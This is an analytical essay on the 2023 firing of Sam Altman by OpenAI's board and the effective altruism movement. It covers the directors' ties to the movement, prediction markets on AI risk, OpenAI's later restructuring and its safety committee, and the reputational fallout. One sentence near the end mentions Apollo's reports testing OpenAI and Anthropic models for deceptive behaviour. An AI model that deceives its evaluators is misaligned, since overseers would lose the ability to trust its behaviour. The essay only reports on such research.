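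In Larks's thread, Kevin Lacker called the affair a disaster for the movement and wanted "the EAs on the board" to explain themselves, and to step down if they had made a mistake. Someone replied that the directors owed the movement no explanation, and that only OpenAI's staff and the people who had appointed the directors could demand one. The reply is correct about authority, because no effective altruist organisation could tell an OpenAI director how to vote, and there is no sign that any tried. But a person who acts without instructions can still be a fair example of whom a movement trains, employs and trusts with its own charities, so the denial answers Khosla's charge better than Pace's.

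The evidence is strongest for the denial that the movement's ideas caused the firing. Toner said when she left that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recalls, and the testimony of 2026 supports her account. Lovely added that two of the four people who fired Altman held senior posts at multi-billion-dollar companies they had co-founded, and had only shallow ties to the movement. He asked whether the other two were supposed to have infected them with their inexperience. It is a fair question, and the two effective altruists could not have fired Altman alone, because the board needed all four votes. A forum user made a similar guess about Altman's earlier campaign against Toner, suggesting that the movement mattered less than whether a director was a yes-man or was sometimes willing to disagree with Altman.

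Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this. To many people it sounded like sect doctrine. Asked about it in his deposition, Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would agree, though in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. So Sutskever, a co-founder with no known ties to effective altruism, accepted the principle and rejected only its application. The principle follows from OpenAI having a mission separate from its own survival. Effective altruism may have made Toner more willing than Sutskever to apply it, but nobody has shown that it did.

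None of this justifies how the directors carried out the firing. Lovely thought the movement deserved little of the blame, but he also thought it needed more respect for experience and more contact with the rest of the world. He criticised its habit of trusting exceptional individuals over well-built institutions, which is at least relevant to a strategy that relied on two or three people on a board.

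Readers who disliked only the label were not disowning the directors. "Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley are out" states the same facts as the original title and is more polite, but a newcomer to the forum would not learn from it why the news was posted there.

### Fair corrections and new definitions

Someone who denies that a failed director was ever an effective altruist may be right, or may be changing the definition to save a claim, like the man who insists that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown one who has, replies that no *true* Scotsman would. We can tell which by asking whether the person's test for being an effective altruist would have given the same answer before the failure.

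D'Angelo is easy to rule out, because nobody on the forum had claimed him as an effective altruist before the firing. Forum posts also count against anyone who would now disown Toner and McCauley. SiebeRozendal identified them as the two directors with ties to the movement on 18 November, when the board could still seem to have won. Four days later, Fermi–Dirac Distribution described them as two members the movement "had" on the board.

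Lacker wrote in his complaint that effective altruism "depends on being effective." By that definition, the directors would not have counted as effective altruists. Nobody who fails badly enough could be one, so the movement could never be responsible for a failure. Lacker didn't draw that conclusion, and wanted the directors to answer for themselves as effective altruists. But his definition repeats the confusion Toner had described nine years earlier, when she warned that the name turns membership into a claim of success.

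Her own definition does not have this fault. She wrote that if you are honestly trying to work out how to do the most good, "that's that", and the question of who counts becomes moot. A director who tried honestly and failed would still count as an effective altruist. But outsiders can't check whether someone's purpose is honest, and nearly anyone can claim that it is, including Altman, who heads a company whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. One admirer of the post conceded that it describes what the movement aspires to be more than what it is. Another forum user replied to it at length in 2019, arguing that effective altruism is an ideology as well as a question.

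Jobs, grants and board seats are better evidence of who should answer for what happened than self-description or sincerity. They leave records that predate the failure. Those records also help identify the people who made the appointments, who are easy to forget when the argument is about whether an appointee was a real effective altruist.

The movement had faced the problem before with Bankman-Fried, who passed all four tests. He called himself an effective altruist, funded the movement's causes, shared its views and was a trustee of the American branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. By March 2024 the Centre's chief executive had said that Bankman-Fried stood for neither the movement's ideas nor its supporters. That is fair as a statement about ideas, because hardly any effective altruists defend fraud. It would be much less fair to say the same of Toner, because many effective altruists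 thought she was right to fire Altman. Such a statement also doesn't address how either of them came to be appointed to a board. Lovely recalls that employees who resigned from Bankman-Fried's trading firm in 2018 warned the Centre that he could not be trusted, and that he stayed on its board until 2019.

Outsiders applied the label too broadly, which is the opposite of the error insiders could have made. After the firing went wrong, Semafor reported that D'Angelo had deep ties to effective altruism, and The Daily Beast wrote that the whole board had tacit or explicit links to it. Gizmodo described the movement as a plan for well-meaning people to get extremely rich and give the money away, which some members do, but which has no bearing on any of the four directors' reasons for firing Altman. Forum users also kept tracking directors' ties. When OpenAI named three more directors in March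 2024, a post there noted that none seemed to have a significant connection to the movement, though one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, had at least said positive things about it.

Toner may yet want to disown effective altruism, and she would have a better claim to do so than most. In 2014 she wrote that she could imagine no longer agreeing with the people who identified with the movement, but could not imagine ceasing to ask how to do the most good.

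## What the crisis did to AI safety and to the movement's standing

Whether or not Toner and McCauley called themselves effective altruists, the firing affected the movement. Effective altruists cared most about whether it had made an AI catastrophe more or less likely, and many also worried about the movement's reputation. The two are linked, because a movement that people distrust will struggle to persuade companies and governments to be careful. But the firing could have hurt the movement's reputation and still reduced the risk, and for a day or two some people on LessWrong thought it had.

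### The hope that OpenAI would fall apart

*Dialogue on the Claim* is a LessWrong debate from the days when Altman and most of his staff seemed to be heading for Microsoft. One participant thought this would clearly be good. The people at OpenAI most eager to build powerful AI quickly would join a slow bureaucracy that, in this participant's view, had let LinkedIn decline after buying it. Whatever remained of OpenAI would either close or focus on safety. The company arguably leading the race would drop out, giving everyone else more time.

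The other participant expected Altman to cut through Microsoft's bureaucracy and perhaps end up running much of the company, which had far more money than OpenAI and fewer people worried about AI's dangers. Both agreed that a lot depended on how productive OpenAI's researchers would be there. Nobody found out, because Altman returned to his job at OpenAI. A note added 36 hours later acknowledged that this model had quickly become less plausible.

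In the thread that Fermi–Dirac Distribution started, SiebeRozendal offered a theory, labelled "pure speculation (maybe just cope)", that the directors knew firing Altman would cause a huge backlash and did it to strengthen their negotiating position. On this theory, they could control him only by threatening to let OpenAI collapse, and firing him made the threat believable because it showed that they would accept heavy losses. In this account, they expected to lose their own seats and hoped to get a safety-conscious board in return.

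SiebeRozendal soon called this theory "evermore unlikely" for two reasons. If OpenAI had collapsed, much of it would have moved to Microsoft, which the directors would have wanted to prevent. The directors had also apparently produced no evidence of wrongdoing, and if they had planned a negotiation, they would presumably have prepared their evidence first.

Once Microsoft had promised everyone a job, the staff would have lost little if OpenAI collapsed, while the directors would have lost the company they were supposed to govern. In the thread Larks had opened, SiebeRozendal shared an article reporting that OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million and depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft could therefore have ruined OpenAI at least as easily as the board could. Zvi noticed that Altman's message to staff on his return praised a leadership team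 that was ready to run the company without him, and concluded that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone had chosen to carry on. If he was right, OpenAI was in danger because the staff threatened to leave, and the threat was useful to Altman.

WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not expected to destabilise OpenAI contradicts most of the theory. The Manifold prediction market *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI broadly accurate?* covers a version of the theory in which the directors made a reasonable tactical decision and came away the main winners. Its price was 26 per cent in February 2026, but only 18 people had traded.

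The directors seem to have briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have taken OpenAI out of the race. The source is Scott Alexander's summary of what Sutskever said, reproduced on the archive page *Altman*. Sutskever suggested that the merger was Toner's idea, which Toner says is false. When the merger was still a rumour, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) that he might have tried it himself in the board's position, because people worried about AI generally think that fewer leading companies would be safer. A brief discussion is poor evidence that the board fired Altman to bring about a merger.

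### Betting on the effect

About four hours after the firing, Jonas Vollmer opened a prediction market titled *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* and announced it in Larks's thread. It drew about 500 traders. Vollmer said he would ask people he trusted on the subject to choose between "reduced" and "increased", and settle the market by majority. When a trader asked who they were, he said he might survey people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. After Altman's return, he clarified that the question covered all the consequences of the board's decision, so the market would still count.

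One early trader bet against a reduction when the market's price was 32 per cent. In the spring of 2024, as safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, another trader's purchases raised the price to 15 per cent. It had risen to 20 per cent by September, two months before the market was due to close.

A price of 20 per cent is compatible with a community fairly evenly divided over whether the firing had reduced the risk or made things worse, because traders were predicting only which side would win a majority in Vollmer's poll. If he picked 25 people at random from a community in which 42 per cent thought the firing had reduced the risk, "reduced" would win about one time in five. The price also doesn't show how large the effect was, because the poll had no option for "made no difference".

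The poll could only record what Vollmer's acquaintances thought after one year, so its result also depended on whom he chose. Traders were betting on his opinion of who was trustworthy, and one of them agreed with another's argument but hesitated because "I don't know who Jonas is going to poll". The people he had in mind belonged to the circle whose two directors had just lost their seats, so they were likely to err in the same direction. The meaning of "AI risk" was also uncertain. One trader had assumed it meant extinction, then realised that the description didn't say so. Another wanted to settle the market as "reduced" because ChatGPT had already filled the web with bad text, which is a complaint about Altman's earlier decisions.

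The traders' arguments are more useful than the price, and most of them are about what would have happened if the board had not fired Altman that week. One trader thought the board would have taken longer and prepared its case, or cut his pay, or moved him to another post. Compared with that, the trader argued, the firing had increased one man's power and set off "an avalanche of EA criticism". The reply was that waiting would never have made the board more capable, and that the board would have lost control slowly, with few people noticing.

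Alexander found the same difficulty when he wrote about the market two weeks after the crisis. He called the pessimistic case very strong because everything was back to where it had started, except that AI companies now had a grudge against people worried about safety. The weaker, optimistic case was that Altman would otherwise have taken control of the board and turned OpenAI into an unconstrained company. He thought Vollmer might compare the outcome with that worse alternative and decide that the risk had fallen.

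Among the other traders, one feared lasting damage, with AI companies no longer putting people who worried about extinction on their boards and avoiding strict governance altogether. Another thought the scandal would be useful because it had shown governments that they could not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and because researchers who left OpenAI would be freer to describe what they had seen. At first, agreements not to criticise the company left those researchers less free to speak than this trader had hoped.

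### How much nonprofit control survived

OpenAI's later restructuring is the best available test of the optimistic case. Alexander had described the new directors as "standard Silicon Valley business types" with a "fig-leaf legal obligation" to put humanity above shareholders. He thought the firing had shown investors how dangerous nonprofit control could be to them, and that even this weak obligation made them nervous. He expected Altman to get the board's permission to change the structure and thought the main obstacles would be legal and regulatory.

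In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and a general grantmaking role. The attorneys general of California and Delaware refused to accept it, and OpenAI agreed to a different structure in October 2025.

| | Before the restructuring | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company | The nonprofit's board controlled it directly | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
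| Dangerous models | The board could refuse to release them | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release |
| Mission and profit | The mission came first | The mission comes first on safety and security |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Whatever remained after investors' capped returns | 26 per cent of the company, about $130 billion at the time, with a right to more if its value rises tenfold |
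| Artificial general intelligence | Microsoft's licence would end when OpenAI built it | Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 and can sell such systems |
| Outside supervision | Ordinary oversight of charities | The attorneys general meet senior staff four times a year and get notice of changes that would weaken their supervision |

The nonprofit's biggest loss is its exclusive claim on artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI can now sell like any other product. It kept much more of its control over safety. The OpenAI Foundation says its safety committee governs practices across the whole company.

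That committee had four members when the new structure began, all part-time volunteers with no permanent staff of their own. One was D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to fire Altman and still had a seat. The committee can stop a product worth billions of dollars, but the directors of 2023 also had great power on paper. One advantage of the new arrangement is that the attorneys general can sue if the company ignores its commitments, so the outcome no longer depends only on whether a few directors stand firm.

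Another Manifold market was on whether the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley would look independent of Altman, the company and Microsoft after a year. The answer would probably be "no" if the board and the company clashed and Altman got most of what he wanted. The market's creator planned to settle it by personal judgement and called the question "incredibly fuzzy and subjective". The same test suits the company's December 2024 proposal to sideline the nonprofit, although that came after the market's one-year limit. The nonprofit's own directors do not seem to have stopped the proposal.

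The firing deserves little credit for the fact that nonprofit control survived. If Alexander was right about investors, it helped bring on the attempt to remove that control, which the attorneys general defeated with powers they had before the firing. The crisis may have made officials more alert, as some of Vollmer's traders hoped, but the plan to remove nonprofit control would have given them enough reason to act.

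### Hostility in Silicon Valley

People on the EA Forum were worrying about the movement's reputation before they knew why the board had acted. On 18 November JWS wrote that effective altruists could be drawn into "one-way fights" without realising it, and that this looked like one. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had been something of a joke among people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, but JWS thought it was about to become more serious. By the next day the forum's discussion of which directors had ties to the movement was circulating on Twitter.

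On 20 November, HenryStanley described a backlash that began as anger at OpenAI for firing a popular chief executive and then turned on "EA", "woke" and "decelerationist" types. Nick Cammarata's Twitter posts saying the movement had done him and his friends enormous harm had reached 500,000 views. HenryStanley thought the claims were wrong but expected a lot of damage to the movement's reputation, especially if the board did not explain itself.

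A commenter on *Dialogue on the Claim* thought the firing had radicalised thousands of people in technology, who would now reject any proposal made in the name of AI safety. The commenter suggested that this might not have happened if the board had arranged a dignified exit for Altman. Someone replied that Altman would never have agreed to go quietly. Another reader saw a possible benefit in that people who had once thought Altman's support for some regulation extreme might now see it as a middle position.

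The two participants in that debate disagreed about how long such damage lasts. One recalled that effective altruists had also expected disaster after Bankman-Fried's fraud, and that a year later things "just [weren't] that bad". The other replied that some harms are hard to see, since someone with known ties to the movement might be turned down for a senior government post and nobody would announce the reason. When the first participant asked how much the loss of trust from the board's mistakes had raised the chance of catastrophe, the other declined to give a number.

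Most of this evidence comes from people who read Twitter constantly, and they disagreed with one another. One trader in Vollmer's market thought the blowback in the technology world was substantial, while another saw little animosity outside "the tiny e/acc crowd". None of them cited a survey, and people in the middle of an online argument are likely to overestimate how many others are following it. Only polling from before and after November 2023 could show whether the wider public noticed.

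The hostility did last on Twitter, by then called X. JWS (2023) started an annual thread of awards for good posts, and wrote in the December 2024 edition that effective altruists on X were under attack from all directions. JWS also identified less with the movement than before. But the firing was only one possible cause, since Bankman-Fried was convicted the month it happened.

The crisis also hurt people who had nothing to do with AI. In March 2024 an EA Forum user argued that people's answers to "what went wrong" depend on what they believe about AI. Those who expect powerful AI soon will worry most that the movement helped OpenAI build it, while others will think that the movement let AI take over its public image, so that charities working on other problems suffered when the board's plan failed.

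### An explanation that stuck

The same user complained that many people had a ready-made explanation of the crisis, that effective altruists had attempted a coup because of far-fetched fears about the future. Shear and then WilmerHale had contradicted it.

Even sympathetic writers could make a similar mistake. In early 2025 Alexander, who had followed the crisis closely, wrote that the idealists on OpenAI's board "got cold feet and fired Altman", which most readers would take to mean they were afraid of the technology. In April he reported that a new book had revealed the real reason, which was that Altman "wasn't consistently candid". He added, "Not sure what I expected." The board had given that reason on the first day, but it offered no examples, so the reason sounded like a cover for something more dramatic.

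The effective altruist organization 80,000 Hours has since told the story in the fourth video on its channel, AI in Context. One EA Forum reader who had once tried and failed to remove "a mini version of Sam Altman" identified with Toner. Another praised the video for showing what people face when they try to put goodness first. Both comments come from the movement's own forum, so they don't show that the video changed anyone's mind outside the movement.

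### Relations with OpenAI

The EA Forum commenter who called the directors "the good guys" also wrote that the crisis had divided the AI safety community from OpenAI's staff. To the commenter, this seemed worse than the anger on Twitter, because safety researchers inside the company were natural allies. Another user believed that most of those researchers had also turned against the board. In March 2024 an EA Forum user called it a really bad sign that Joshua Achiam, who did good work at OpenAI, seemed to dislike effective altruism so much.

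One participant in *Dialogue on the Claim* had imagined how this might matter if outside researchers made a discovery that was important for controlling AI. Jan Leike would be convinced but annoyed, and Sutskever would feel unable to promote an idea from the people who had tried to fire Altman. Both men left OpenAI within six months, and Leike joined Anthropic. Their resignations made the imagined conversation irrelevant, but left fewer people at OpenAI for outsiders to persuade.

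OpenAI's relations with Open Philanthropy also seem to have suffered. A LessWrong commenter who was criticising the funder for excessive caution wrote that the firing had "thoroughly burned" its bridges with OpenAI. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded when people criticised OpenAI because it had no goodwill left there to protect, but warned that much of this was speculation. If it is true, the crisis removed one of the reasons for the silence that had weakened the directors' position.

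For some people connected with the funder, the break with OpenAI was temporary. By 2026 OpenAI had asked Redwood Research for help, and the OpenAI Foundation had given Christiano a seat on its board, praising him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". His appointment is evidence against the prediction that AI companies would keep people worried about AI safety off their boards, though it came almost three years after the firing.

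### Legitimacy and competence

In the December 2024 awards thread, JWS recommended *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo that urged people working on AI safety to concentrate on legitimacy and competence. JWS already feared that the field had a "legitimacy problem". For example, JWS thought that lost trust in the field partly explained the divided response to reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The debate on LessWrong had predicted this kind of harm, in which people judge safety research by who it comes from.

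Ngo has also told effective altruists that their movement went through three periods. Its members first worked out their ideas, then raised money and founded organisations. In the third period, what they do affects the whole world, and he listed the fall of Bankman-Fried's company, the launch of ChatGPT and "various OpenAI dramas" among the signs that it had begun. He did not go on to judge the directors who fired Altman.

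He argued that habits from the second period become dangerous in the third. A funder can back many long shots, because a failure costs only the money and one great success pays for the rest. Someone trying to shape the rules for AI can do as much harm as good, and has to make sure the effect is positive. As a warning, he argued that environmentalism had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He also wanted sensitive matters handled by people whose evident good character makes others willing to work with them, rather than by people driven by guilt and a sense of heroic duty.

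The OpenAI board seat fits this account well. In 2017 it was one long shot among a funder's many grants. By November 2023 the person holding it could help unsettle the whole company, and if she failed, people who had never heard of the grant would bear some of the harm. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but hardly anyone whose cooperation they needed accepted their decision, and the way they carried it out made them look incompetent.

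Legitimacy is a harder rule to apply, because it depends on whose acceptance counts. OpenAI's board existed to resist commercial pressure when necessary, and it could not have waited for the approval of investors and staff who were about to sell their shares. But it could have sought support from people without a stake in the company. The two attorneys general who held OpenAI to its mission in 2025 were elected officials, and they spent a year reviewing its plans before settling the terms.
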